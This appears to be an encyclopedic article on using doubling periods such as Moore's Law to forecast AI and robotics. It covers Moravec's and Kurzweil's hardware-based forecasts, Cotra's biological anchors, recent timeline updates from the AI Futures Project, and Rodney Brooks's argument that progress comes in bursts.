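# Doubling periods as a basis for forecasting AI and robotics

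## Moore's Law and the arithmetic of doubling periods

A doubling period is the time a growing quantity takes to double or, for a falling cost, the time it takes to halve. When a technology improves by the same percentage every year, its doubling period stays constant, and forecasters can use it to extend the trend into the future (extrapolation). The best-known example is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a regular interval, which has been about two years since 1975.

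Some researchers have tried to predict when capable AI and robots will arrive from the steady growth of computing power. Critics of this method think that progress in these fields comes in bursts, which a doubling period does not predict. Their objection is about how regular progress is, and a field that advances in bursts may still advance quickly.

### What Moore observed

Moore's Law began as an argument about cost. Gordon Moore directed research at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early maker of integrated circuits, which carry many electronic components on one piece of silicon. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) explained that adding components to a simple chip lowers the cost of each component, because they share the same silicon and package. Past a certain complexity, too many chips are faulty and the cost per component rises again. The cost per component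 is therefore lowest at some number in between, which was about 50 in 1965. That number had been doubling roughly every year, and Moore saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years, which would bring it to 65,000 by 1975.

Moore based his prediction on a line drawn through only five points, from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. He did not expect it to be very precise. The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore* quotes him as saying later that he was only trying to get across that the technology had a future. His friend Carver Mead, of Caltech, called the prediction a law.

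The forecast still held up well. Ten years later Moore, by then at Intel, reported that complexity had approximately doubled every year since 1959, the year of the first planar transistor. Sixteen yearly doublings make a factor of about 65,000, and Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, split that factor into its causes. Larger chips contributed a factor of about 20 and finer lines about 32, or 640 together. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what he called cleverness, meaning designs that used less of the surface for wiring and insulation and more for working components. The densest memory chips had little wasted space left to remove, so he thought cleverness could add at most another factor of four. He therefore expected the pace to slow, by the end of the decade, to a doubling about every two years.

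Extrapolating the trend from 1959 to 1975 would have led Moore to predict another decade of yearly doubling. He arrived at a slower rate by examining what had caused the growth. Mollick (2006) quotes a description of Moore's Law as "the only stable ruler" on which companies can rely, and finds this praise odd because Moore changed the doubling period after ten years.

### Four quantities that share one name

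Moore insisted that he never gave the 18-month doubling period that many people associate with his law, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Moore's Law proposed*. That figure describes processor speed rather than the number of transistors. The computer architect David Patterson, in a talk summary on O'Reilly's conference site, said processor performance used to double every 18 months. *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture* (Hennessy and Patterson, 2018) puts the growth of those years at 60% a year, which also doubles performance in about 18 months. Confusing the two quantities did little harm for a long time, because smaller transistors were also faster.

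Price-performance is the amount of computation that a fixed sum of money buys. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) measures it for graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, in arithmetic operations per second per dollar, adjusted for inflation. It depends on prices as well as chip performance, so a price cut on an existing chip improves it, and price increases can cancel out the gains from better chips.

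What software can do often improves much faster than the other three quantities, because better methods can bring large gains on unchanged hardware. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected past and present prices for running AI models on standard tests. They found that the price of a given score at the frontier has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, which means it halves every four or five months. No measure of chips has improved nearly that fast, so most of the fall must have come from something other than chips.

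### The formula

If a quantity starts at x₀ and doubles every d years, then after t years it stands at

x(t) = x₀ · 2^(t/d)

The exponent t/d is the number of doublings in time t. Taking base-2 logarithms of both sides gives log₂ x(t) = log₂ x₀ + t/d, the equation of a straight line with slope 1/d. This is why charts of Moore's Law use a logarithmic scale, on which each equal step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor. Exponential growth appears as a straight line on this scale, a shorter doubling period makes the line steeper, and any slowing appears as a bend.

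The same relation can be used to find the doubling period from two measurements. The number of doublings is log₂ of the ratio of the later value to the earlier one, and the doubling period is the elapsed time divided by that number. Moore's forecast of a rise from 50 components to 65,000 in ten years is a ratio of 1,300, or about 10.3 doublings, which implies a doubling period of just under a year. When factors multiply, their doublings add. Of the 16 doublings that Moore explained in 1975, larger chips accounted for 4.3, finer lines for 5 and cleverness for about 6.6. Without cleverness, the other two factors would have produced 9.3 doublings in 16 years, or one every 1.7 years, not far from the two years he announced.

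Small differences in the doubling period matter a great deal over long spans.

| Doubling period | Growth over 10 years | Growth over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1,024-fold | about 1,000,000-fold |
| 18 months | about 100-fold | about 10,000-fold |
| 24 months | 32-fold | 1,024-fold |
| 36 months | about 10-fold | about 100-fold |

Someone who confuses the 18-month doubling period for processor speed with the 24-month doubling period for transistor counts will be wrong by a factor of about three after ten years, ten after twenty and a hundred after forty.

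Forecast dates are less sensitive than forecast levels to errors in the doubling period. Suppose an event requires a 1,000-fold improvement, which is ten doublings. It arrives in 15 years if each doubling takes 18 months, and in 20 years if each takes 24. The dates differ by only five years, although after 20 years the two rates give levels that differ by a factor of about ten. Underestimating the required improvement by a factor of ten also has a limited effect, since the extra 3.3 doublings add between five and seven years at these rates. Much of the appeal of forecasting with doubling periods is that a forecaster can be very unsure how much computing a task needs and still give a fairly narrow range of years. That range is meaningful only if enough computing is what brings the event about.

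### S-curves

No quantity in the physical world doubles for ever. Many follow an S-curve, which starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off at a limit. The standard version is the logistic curve, in which growth at each moment is

y′ = k · (1 − y/L) · y

where L is the ceiling and k the initial growth rate. The bracket is the share of the ceiling still unused. While y is tiny the bracket is almost exactly 1, and what remains, y′ = k · y, is plain exponential growth. Between 0.1% and 10% of the ceiling, for instance, the quantity doubles more than six times while its percentage growth rate drops by only about a tenth. A little noise in the data would hide that completely. The turning point, after which the yearly gains start to shrink, comes at half the ceiling.

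Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) showed in *Sigmoids behaving badly* that early data contain plenty of information about the growth rate k and hardly any about the ceiling L. They also constructed S-curves that are exactly exponential up to half their ceiling, so a forecaster with unlimited, perfect measurements from the early part still could not tell a low ceiling from a high one. A forecaster who fits a logistic curve anyway will get a number for the ceiling, but that number comes from the choice of formula.

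This is a problem for both kinds of forecast. Extending an exponential may miss a slowdown that nobody could have foreseen. Fitting an S-curve instead tends to predict a slowdown that never comes, because, as the review *Forecasting* (2020) warns, the fitted curve flattens as early and as low as the procedure allows. Sandberg and colleagues give the example of "peak oil" forecasters, who repeatedly predicted that world production would soon peak while it kept rising.

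METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had found that their time horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that it can complete with a 50% success rate. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to the same data and got a turning point of 6 June 2025. They said that the data alone could not rule out either curve and that they were offering an alternative, not a refutation. In February 2026, the same month, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* reported that METR's newest result showed the trend speeding up, which is hard to reconcile with a turning point eight months earlier.

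Their more substantial idea is to treat ability as a product of several technologies, each on its own S-curve. They prove that such a product keeps climbing, at a gradually falling rate, until the last curve turns. A trend can therefore look like one smooth exponential when it is really a succession of technologies, and it lasts only as long as new ones arrive. Moore's three factors of 1975 had the same structure, and one of them was about to stop contributing. Kressel, in a chapter for the OECD, makes a similar point about the wider history of electronics, which is that established lines of innovation reach diminishing returns and then something unanticipated can raise the rate of progress again.

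### Chips in 2026

Processor speed was the first measure to stop growing quickly. The power a chip draws depends on its capacitance, the square of its voltage and its clock frequency, the number of cycles it runs each second. For decades smaller transistors had less capacitance and ran on lower voltage, so designers could raise the frequency without overheating the chip, an effect known as Dennard scaling. Horowitz (2014) gives two reasons why this stopped in the early 2000s. Processors reached about 100 watts, the most that a cheap heatsink and a reasonably quiet fan can carry away, and voltages could not fall much further because the transistors had begun to leak current. Clock frequencies have stayed at 3 to 5 billion cycles a second since then, according to Perkowitz's *The physics of novel computation*, and makers have added more processing units to each chip instead. By 2018 Hennessy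 and Patterson put the latest annual gain in a single unit's speed at 3%. At that rate speed takes 23 years to double, up from a year and a half.

Transistor counts are still growing, but more slowly. In 2023 Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, said that they were doubling "closer to every three years" and that a modern factory cost about $20 billion, twice as much as seven or eight years before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's CEO says Moore's Law is slowing to a three-year cadence*. In November 2026, after leaving Intel, he still denied that the law was dead, according to the Chinese news report *前英特尔 CEO 基辛格* (IT之家, 2026). He also said that AI needs a 10,000-fold leap in efficiency, and was looking to optics, cooling, power delivery, materials and packaging to provide it. A 10,000-fold gain is 13.3 doublings, which would take 40 years at one every three years.

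Whether Moore's Law still holds depends on how it is defined. Intel's *Press Kit* defines it as a doubling of transistor counts every two years "with minimal rise in cost". Hutcheson (2025), a declared champion of the law for 40 years, now calls it dead in *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law* because the cost of a given area of silicon is rising faster than the number of transistors that fit on it. If he is right, the cost per transistor is rising, and the economic argument Moore made in 1965 no longer holds, even though transistor counts continue to grow.

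This slowdown came while computing was still far from its final physical limit. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an analysis in MIT Technology Review, lists similar slowdowns in magnetic storage, optical fibre and computation per unit of energy. Yet it puts the theoretical limit on computing speed some 35 orders of magnitude above present technology, which leaves room for about 116 doublings. Knowing that limit would not have helped predict when the slowdowns would begin.

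The price-performance of AI chips has continued to improve quickly. For each quarter from 2023 to 2025, the research group Epoch AI divided the combined computing performance of all the chips in its sales data by what buyers paid for them, in constant dollars. The result rose by about 49% a year, a doubling period of 1.7 years. Designers have got more out of each transistor by building chips for the arithmetic that AI uses, but in slides from January 2026, Hennessy judged the easy gains from that approach "largely harvested".

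The 1.7-year doubling period is an average of very uneven growth. Price-performance grew at only 6% a year until mid-2024, then nearly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell generation came to dominate spending, so the whole series contains one big changeover. A longer comparison supports the figure. Nvidia's GB300, on sale since 2025, gives about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 did in 2016. That is 5.2 doublings in nine years, or one every 1.7 years. Epoch AI's margin of error for annual growth runs from 36% to 66%, which compounds over a decade to a gain of anywhere from 22-fold to 159-fold. The figures also rely on the peak speeds in manufacturers' specifications, which real workloads may not reach.

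### From one quantity to another

The doubling periods described so far can be used to forecast only when a given number of transistors or amount of computation will be reached. Forecasting AI or robotics requires applying a doubling period to capability. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) does this by extrapolating from the length of task that AI models complete with 80% success, which has been doubling about every seven months. It concludes that by 2030 AI will be roughly 5,000 times "more capable" than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The arithmetic is right, since 5,000-fold growth is 12.3 doublings, which take a little over seven years. But an AI that can complete tasks 5,000 times as long is not obviously 5,000 times as capable, and there is no agreed unit for measuring when capability has doubled. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines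 many tests into one score, the best models have gained a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). This growth is linear, so it has no fixed doubling period.

The roboticist Hans Moravec reasoned more carefully from the speed of computers to the arrival of robots with human abilities. A forecast like his needs a trend that continues, an estimate of how much computing such robots require, and some reason to think that a lack of computing is what has delayed them. The doubling formula provides none of these. The dispute is over whether a doubling period found in one quantity, such as the computation a dollar buys, can be used to predict when something else will happen, such as a machine becoming able to do a person's job.

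## The case for dating AI and robots from hardware trends

To use the price of computing to predict when robots would arrive, Moravec had to measure brains and computers in the same unit. He used MIPS (millions of instructions per second), an older measure of computer speed. Once he had a figure in MIPS for the human brain, he could use the trend in computer prices to estimate when an affordable machine would match it.

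### From the retina to the brain

Moravec built robots that could see at Carnegie Mellon University, and he took his conversion rate from the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understand the retina well, and programmers had already written robot software that does some of the same work. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, reasoned as follows:

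1. The retina sends signals to the brain along about a million nerve fibres. Each fibre reports on edges or movement in one small patch of the image about ten times a second, so the retina makes about 10 million detections a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. If the rest of it computes as densely as the retina does, matching the whole brain takes 100 million MIPS.

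The last step is the boldest, and Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, called it a "risky extrapolation" that would have to serve until something better came along. His figure is also too low for a simulation of the brain, since it works out to only 1,000 instructions per neuron per second, and a real neuron can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses a second. He assumed that efficient programs would instead reproduce what thousands of neurons do together.

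Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary chess program uses about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. Kasparov would match Deep Blue if he could apply about a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess, which Moravec found plausible for the best player in history. This is weak support, because nobody had measured that fraction. An estimate of a billion MIPS would fit the match equally well if the fraction were one three-hundredth.

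Moravec also checked his estimate of the brain's computing power, 100 million MIPS, against its memory. If each of the brain's 100 trillion connections stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes, or one megabyte per MIPS. Computers had kept roughly that ratio throughout their history. But one byte per connection was a guess, so the match is suggestive at best.

The largest supercomputers of 1998 could perform a few million MIPS, but they cost tens of millions of dollars, and Moravec doubted that anyone would use one just to imitate a single person. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense when their "brains" cost about $1,000. He estimated that the computing power available at a given price had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months by the late 1990s. On that trend, he expected home computers to reach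 100 million MIPS before 2030.

Moravec also responded to people who thought the trend was about to end. In the mid-1970s, when the finest details on chips were approaching 3 micrometres, experienced engineers published many articles arguing that chips could not shrink much further. Progress then sped up. Moravec wrote that the solutions already existed in research laboratories, and that companies paid to develop them when the need arose.

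### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Computers in general became about 100,000 times as powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI made little progress. Moravec argued that computing power could still set the pace of AI, because most AI researchers never received the extra power. *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998) reports that their machines cost $10 million in the mid-1960s, $1 million in the 1970s, $100,000 in the early 1980s and $10,000 by the end of that decade. Spending per machine fell as fast as the price of computing, so a typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS in 1990.

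After that, machines stopped getting cheaper and became more powerful instead, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998. Programs began to read text and recognise speech. According to Moravec's *Rise of the Robots*, an experimental vehicle called Navlab V crossed the United States in 1995, using a 25-MIPS laptop to drive itself more than 95% of the time.

Chess, the most visible branch of AI that kept getting faster computers, serves as a rough comparison group. Computer makers wanted publicity, so they lent chess programmers their best machines throughout the lean decades. The programs' ratings climbed steadily from 800 in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997, while the number of move sequences they could search grew ten-million-fold. Moravec named oil exploration and intelligence gathering as other fields with regular access to the largest machines, but much of that work was secret.

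The economist Robin Hanson found the hypothesis provocative and questioned it in comments published with the 1998 essay. If the typical researcher's computer sets the pace of progress, he asked, why not dismiss most researchers and give the rest supercomputers? Moravec agreed that giving all the equipment to 1% of the laboratories would have made their computers 100 times as powerful, a lead of about seven years, but he thought the political fallout would have cut funding by 90%.

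Hanson's other, harder question was whether progress in vision, speech recognition and chess was representative of AI. Many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they thought processing speed was the obstacle there, and had chosen fields where they thought the obstacle was how much a program knew. Progress that tracks hardware in the first group may therefore be weak evidence about progress in the second. Moravec answered that those researchers had made "a giant mistake" by studying only the conscious surface of thought, and that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs enormous amounts of both computation and knowledge. He offered no evidence that programs would acquire that knowledge on the same schedule as computing power.

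He said he would be proved wrong if computers became as powerful as a whole brain and robots still lacked some human or animal skill. That would mean brains have some ability that computing power alone does not supply.

### Twenty doublings

Moravec judged a typical personal computer of 1999 to be a million times too weak to match a brain. Twenty doublings multiply a quantity by 1,048,576, so closing the gap would take almost exactly 20 doublings. Counting from 1999, the gap would close in 2019 if each doubling took 12 months, in 2029 if it took 18 months, and in 2039 if it took 24 months.

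All three periods come from Moravec's history of computing, and he did not settle on one. In *Rise of the Robots* he wrote that closing the gap would take "only about 30 or 40 years" at the present pace. In his 2000 article, he estimated two or three decades. But he reported a doubling every year for the 1990s, a rate that would close the gap in 20 years. The longer estimates make sense only if he expected a return to the slower rates of earlier decades.

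The forecast date depended less on the size of the gap between computers and the brain than on the doubling period. *Rise of the Robots* also mentions a $1,600 Apple laptop that ran at more than 500 MIPS. The brain was only 200,000 times as powerful as that laptop, which removes 2.3 doublings and brings the date forward by two to five years. Choosing the wrong decade as a guide to the doubling period could shift the date by 20 years.

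### Robots on the same scale

Moravec expected useful robots long before humanlike ones, because simpler animals need much less computing than humans. He estimated that matching a lizard would take 5,000 MIPS, a mouse 100,000 and a monkey 5 million. He predicted that robots with lizard-like minds would be able to do simple chores by about 2010, and that a freely moving machine would have human intellectual abilities by 2040. He thought mechanical arms and bodies were already good enough for manual work.

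Moravec had some grounds for this in his own field. In 1980 the Stanford Cart, a wheeled robot with a camera and a computer of about 1 MIPS, took five hours to cover 30 metres and could locate only a few dozen points in the room. Twenty years later a 1,000-MIPS computer turned a similar number of images into a three-dimensional map with about 100,000 filled cells. Faster hardware was only part of the reason, because in 1992 Moravec's group had found ways to make such maps with a hundredth of the computation, equivalent to 6.6 doublings of computing power.

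Hans Moravec pictured human abilities as a landscape and computing power as water slowly rising over it. Arithmetic and rote memory lie in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social skill on the peaks. Even if the water rises at a steady rate, it can cover one place long before another. The hardware view therefore allows for abilities that appear suddenly and at uneven intervals, and it implies that physical skills will come late.

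An account on the Foresight Institute's website applies the argument to robotics in general: if computing is the bottleneck, Moore's Law will ease it on a known schedule. Its author had just visited Willow Garage, a robotics laboratory, where staff told him that the bottleneck was software. One said they never debated whether to hire another person or put a bigger computer on the robot. But he also heard about a vision module that needed 13 seconds for each image on a standard processor and handled 60 images a second on a graphics processor, a 780-fold gain. The faster version recognised no more objects, but it worked in real time, which a robot moving around a house needs.

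In *Stacking up the exponentials in robotics*, Keay (2026) gives a broader version of the argument, in which cheaper computing improves sensors, simulation and algorithms, and these gains build on one another. Keay also identifies physical obstacles in actuation (the motors and joints that move a robot) and power supply. Moravec's argument covers neither because he took the robot's body for granted.

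### Kurzweil's chain of S-curves

Moravec's forecast needed the price of computing to keep falling for decades, but any one technology eventually reaches its limit. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) gives a general reason to expect the trend to outlast each technology. He argues that every method of computing follows an S-curve, but that as one method levels off, the pressure to find another grows and a new S-curve begins, so the successive curves together form one long exponential.

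Kurzweil's evidence was a chart of 49 calculating machines from across the twentieth century, showing how much speed $1,000 bought. The machines used five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's Law covered only the last of these, and Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over. The doubling period also shortened, from three years before 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966, and to one year by 2001.

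He explained this with a simple model. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers. The speed that a dollar buys is proportional to W, and better computers help engineers learn faster, so W grows in proportion to itself:

W′ = k · W

This is ordinary exponential growth with a constant doubling period. Kurzweil then added spending on computers, N, which was itself growing exponentially:

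W′ = k · N · W

Now the growth rate is k · N, which rises as spending rises, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. The model's weak point is its assumption that k is constant, meaning that a given amount of computing always produces the same percentage gain in knowledge, however many of the easy improvements engineers have already found. The model therefore assumes much of what Kurzweil wanted to show. A new S-curve does not always begin when the old one flattens, as the slowdown in processor speed illustrates.

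Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 20 million billion calculations a second, assuming 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, working 200 times a second. This is 200 times Moravec's estimate. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power around 2023. When computing power per dollar grows fast enough, such differences between estimates have little effect on the date. By the formula Kurzweil fitted to the data, $1,000 buys enough to match Moravec's estimate around 2017 and his own about seven years later. The formula's doubling period also shrinks over time, but if it had stayed at its 2000 value of 1.2 years, the date would be only about four years later.

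Kurzweil applied his law to many other technologies, including genome sequencing. But he said that enough hardware is "necessary but not sufficient" for human-level AI. He expected the software to come mainly from scanning the brain in fine detail and copying its design, and he thought tiny robots in the bloodstream could do the scanning by 2030. He based his hardware date on a century of price data, but his software forecast relied on a scanning technology that did not exist.

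### Cotra and the cost of training

Moravec and Kurzweil estimated the computation needed to run a brain-like program. Modern AI models must also learn from data before anyone can use them, which takes an enormous amount of computation. Moravec anticipated this and imagined factories where supercomputers a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own computer would do the learning, but he did not account for the resources this would require when he estimated his date.

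Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, built her forecast around training compute, the total computation used to train a model. She wanted to date "transformative AI", which Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI* defines as AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, uses the formula

training compute = F · H · K · P^α

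F is the computation the model performs for each second of its experience. Cotra set it at about 10¹⁶ operations, ten times her central estimate for the brain, to allow for the cruder designs of 2020. P is the number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. Her central estimate was about 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly below the number of connections in the brain. K and α describe how much more data a larger model needs.

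H is the horizon length, or how much experience the model needs before it gets a useful signal about how well it is doing. A model that predicts the next word gets this signal almost at once, while one learning to plan over years might need years of simulated experience to get it. Cotra considered any value from one second to several years plausible and called H her biggest source of uncertainty.

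Her median for the training compute ranged from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ operations, depending on H. Those figures are more than 23 doublings apart, or about 35 years of progress at 18 months per doubling. Moravec's calculation gave a narrow range of dates partly because it left this question out.

Cotra weighed these estimates against other biological comparisons, including the computation a brain performs while growing up and the amount evolution needed to produce brains. She then projected when developers could afford the total, allowing for algorithmic progress, which reduces the computation needed for a given result. Her median date was 2050, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The framework uses computation as a proxy for capability, and Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* describes it as treating computation as a key bottleneck. The essay *What Happened With Bio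 Anchors?* credits Cotra with foreseeing the AI boom but considers her date no longer plausible.

### Many small advances

All these forecasts would fail if capable AI depended on one or two discoveries that could come next year or in a century. Moravec argued that engineers could instead build robot intelligence in small steps, without any great theory, because natural intelligence evolved that way through a long series of animals that could each survive.

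Hanson, who had questioned Moravec's reliance on hardware, gave a more general argument for gradual progress. In Overcoming Bias' *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, he explains that research on innovation shows most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements, and he saw the same pattern in computer science. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he adds that living things and industrial economies also improve through many small changes, and that intelligence is probably more like them than like a neat academic theory.

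Hanson's opponent, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a program that discarded all human knowledge of the board game Go and played better as a result. Hanson replied that one large earthquake should not much change anyone's estimate of how often large earthquakes happen, although two in a row would be stronger evidence.

Hanson also proposed using citations to test whether a few big discoveries drive AI. If they do, a few papers should collect an unusually large share of the field's citations, but citations follow almost the same distribution in most disciplines. He later saw that the test might be flawed, because researchers may cite a paper according to its rank within its field, in which case the distribution would look the same however large the top discoveries were. One reader raised a different problem, using the atomic bomb as an example. Many small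 improvements each added nothing to the bomb's explosive yield, but together they raised it from zero to 22 kilotons.

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, argues that competition will make change gradual. He reasons that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build the worse version first. In his view, an AI slightly less capable than the most powerful one would already transform the economy.

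In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano makes a testable prediction. He expects the world economy to double over some four-year period before it doubles in any single year. He calls this a "slow takeoff", but it is slow only relative to a fast takeoff, since doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, far above anything on record. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

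If Hanson and Christiano are right, AI progress should be regular enough to extrapolate. But neither argument shows that hardware determines how fast AI progresses, and a forecaster who accepts them could just as well extrapolate trends in what AI can do.

### From hardware to measured capability

The 2025 model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, still includes training compute, but it estimates how much is needed by extending the trend in METR's time horizons. The group considers this trend better evidence than comparisons with the brain. It does not expect the doubling period to stay constant, because shortages of chips, money or energy could slow the trend and AI that helps with AI research could speed it up.

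The choice of period matters as much as it did for Moravec. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report that Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling period from 5.5 months to 4. Ten doublings then take 40 months instead of 55. He also lowered the time horizon he thought an AI needed to replace human programmers, from three years to one. Partly for these reasons, he moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI good enough that a company with it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

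The group was never sure what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) therefore added a forecast based on how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo's median estimate was that these programmers already worked twice as fast with AI, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain over normal speed therefore has to grow from 1 to 19 times that speed, which takes 4.2 doublings. At five months per doubling, this takes 21 months and gives a date of May 2028.

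The present speed-up is very uncertain. A METR study found a factor of only 1.04 to 1.2, although METR thought the programmers who expected the most from AI had been less likely to take part. Starting from 1.04 adds 4.6 doublings and moves the date to the spring of 2030, a delay of only two years. Moravec based his doubling period on prices going back to 1900, whereas the five-month period here rests largely on surveys, taken seven months apart, in which employees of the AI company Anthropic estimated their own speed-up.

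In November METR reported that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI itself. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7. The chance of such a speedup so soon had been less than 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model. Unless someone deliberately slows progress, they now all expect 2027 to bring a superhuman AI researcher that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers. They put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65%.

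They reached a date for the superhuman researcher by several routes:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the automation of Anthropic's research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up gained per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
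| Use a simple model of AI improving AI | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their full model that match a 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |

The plain exponential gives the latest date. The full model gives the earliest because it assumes that automation will speed up research further. Its date becomes later when Lifland and colleagues also require the model to match a smaller acceleration in May. The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of them use data from the same company.

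Outsiders cannot check the most important of those data. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, which then redacted the key evidence as commercially sensitive, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the shift towards earlier dates but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

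Cotra, who had used hardware trends to forecast a date of 2050, now works at METR. Mother Jones quotes her as saying that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, and that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

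## The case that progress comes in irregular bursts

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who used to direct MIT's computer science and AI laboratory and co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, was once enthusiastic about exponential growth. His 2004 article "The Other Exponentials" praised technologies besides computer chips that were improving very fast. By 2017 he thought the enthusiasm had gone too far. In an essay on seven common mistakes in predictions about AI and robotics, Brooks (2017) called one of them "exponentialism". He accepted that some technologies improve exponentially for a while, but objected to the assumption that AI must be one of them.

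### How exponentials fail

Brooks gives three reasons why an exponential trend can fail. The process may reach a physical limit. Customers may get as much as they want, so nobody pays for the next doubling. Or the process may never have been exponential.

Brooks attributes the long run of Moore's Law to a peculiarity of digital circuits, which only have to detect whether a charge is present. The number of electrons could be halved repeatedly without changing the result, so engineers could keep making everything smaller until so few electrons were left that quantum effects interfered. Brooks thought chips had reached that point by 2017, but the slowdown has been more gradual.

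Brooks's example of satisfied demand is Apple's music player, the iPod. When he had to help raise money for more than 90 research groups at MIT, he used it to show sponsors how fast technology was changing. An iPod costing about $400 held 10 gigabytes of music in 2003, and that capacity doubled every year to reach 160 gigabytes in 2007. Brooks would extend the doubling by a few years and ask what people would do with all that memory in their pockets.

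Capacity in this series doubled four times in four years. At that rate, it would have doubled ten more times by 2017, reaching about 160,000 gigabytes. The top iPhone that year had 256 gigabytes and cost more than $400, and the top iPod had 128, less than the top iPod of 2007. The forecast was more than 600 times too high, even though the trend fit all five data points perfectly. Brooks thinks customers stopped asking for more because 160 gigabytes could hold any reasonable person's whole music collection.

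The fit may have been less perfect than he remembered. The version of the essay in MIT Technology Review dates the same five capacities to 2002, 2003, 2004, 2006 and 2007. That makes the doubling period 15 months instead of 12 and lowers the forecast for 2017 to about 41,000 gigabytes, which is still 160 times too high. Satisfied demand is also only part of the explanation. The 160-gigabyte iPod had a small hard disk, while iPhones use flash memory, which costs more per gigabyte, and disk makers kept selling ever larger drives for other uses. Engineers could have kept raising the iPod's capacity, but people stopped wanting to carry more storage.

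Customers seem less likely to ever have all the AI they want, because a more capable system can take on new kinds of work. Brooks's own argument about AI is different, because he doubts that its progress was ever exponential.

### Deep learning as an isolated event

In 2012 deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, overtook older methods of labelling images. People who saw the sudden improvement expected similar ones at regular intervals. Brooks replied that deep learning had been thirty years in the making, that nobody had predicted its success, and that it was "an isolated event". Some other neglected line of research might produce another jump, but there is no law for how often this happens. AI researchers have no equivalent to shrinking the transistor, which chipmakers could do again and again.

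Brooks told the history at more length in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, published in August 2026. Researchers published the first computational models of neurons in 1943, and by 1960 they had settled on the kind that today's networks still use. They then needed years to work out how a network could learn to recognise an object anywhere in an image, and another twenty years passed before the success of 2012. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, took a further decade. Brooks counts sixty years of research, during which people declared the approach dead many times.

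It is hard to say when a burst of progress began, which is why thirty years in one essay has become sixty in another. It is just as hard to say when a burst is over. Brooks describes a "gold rush" that often follows when a technique works in the laboratory, with major improvements to the same basic idea arriving every six months or so. While it lasted, such a period could look much like steady exponential growth, and it could last long enough for a doubling period to be useful.

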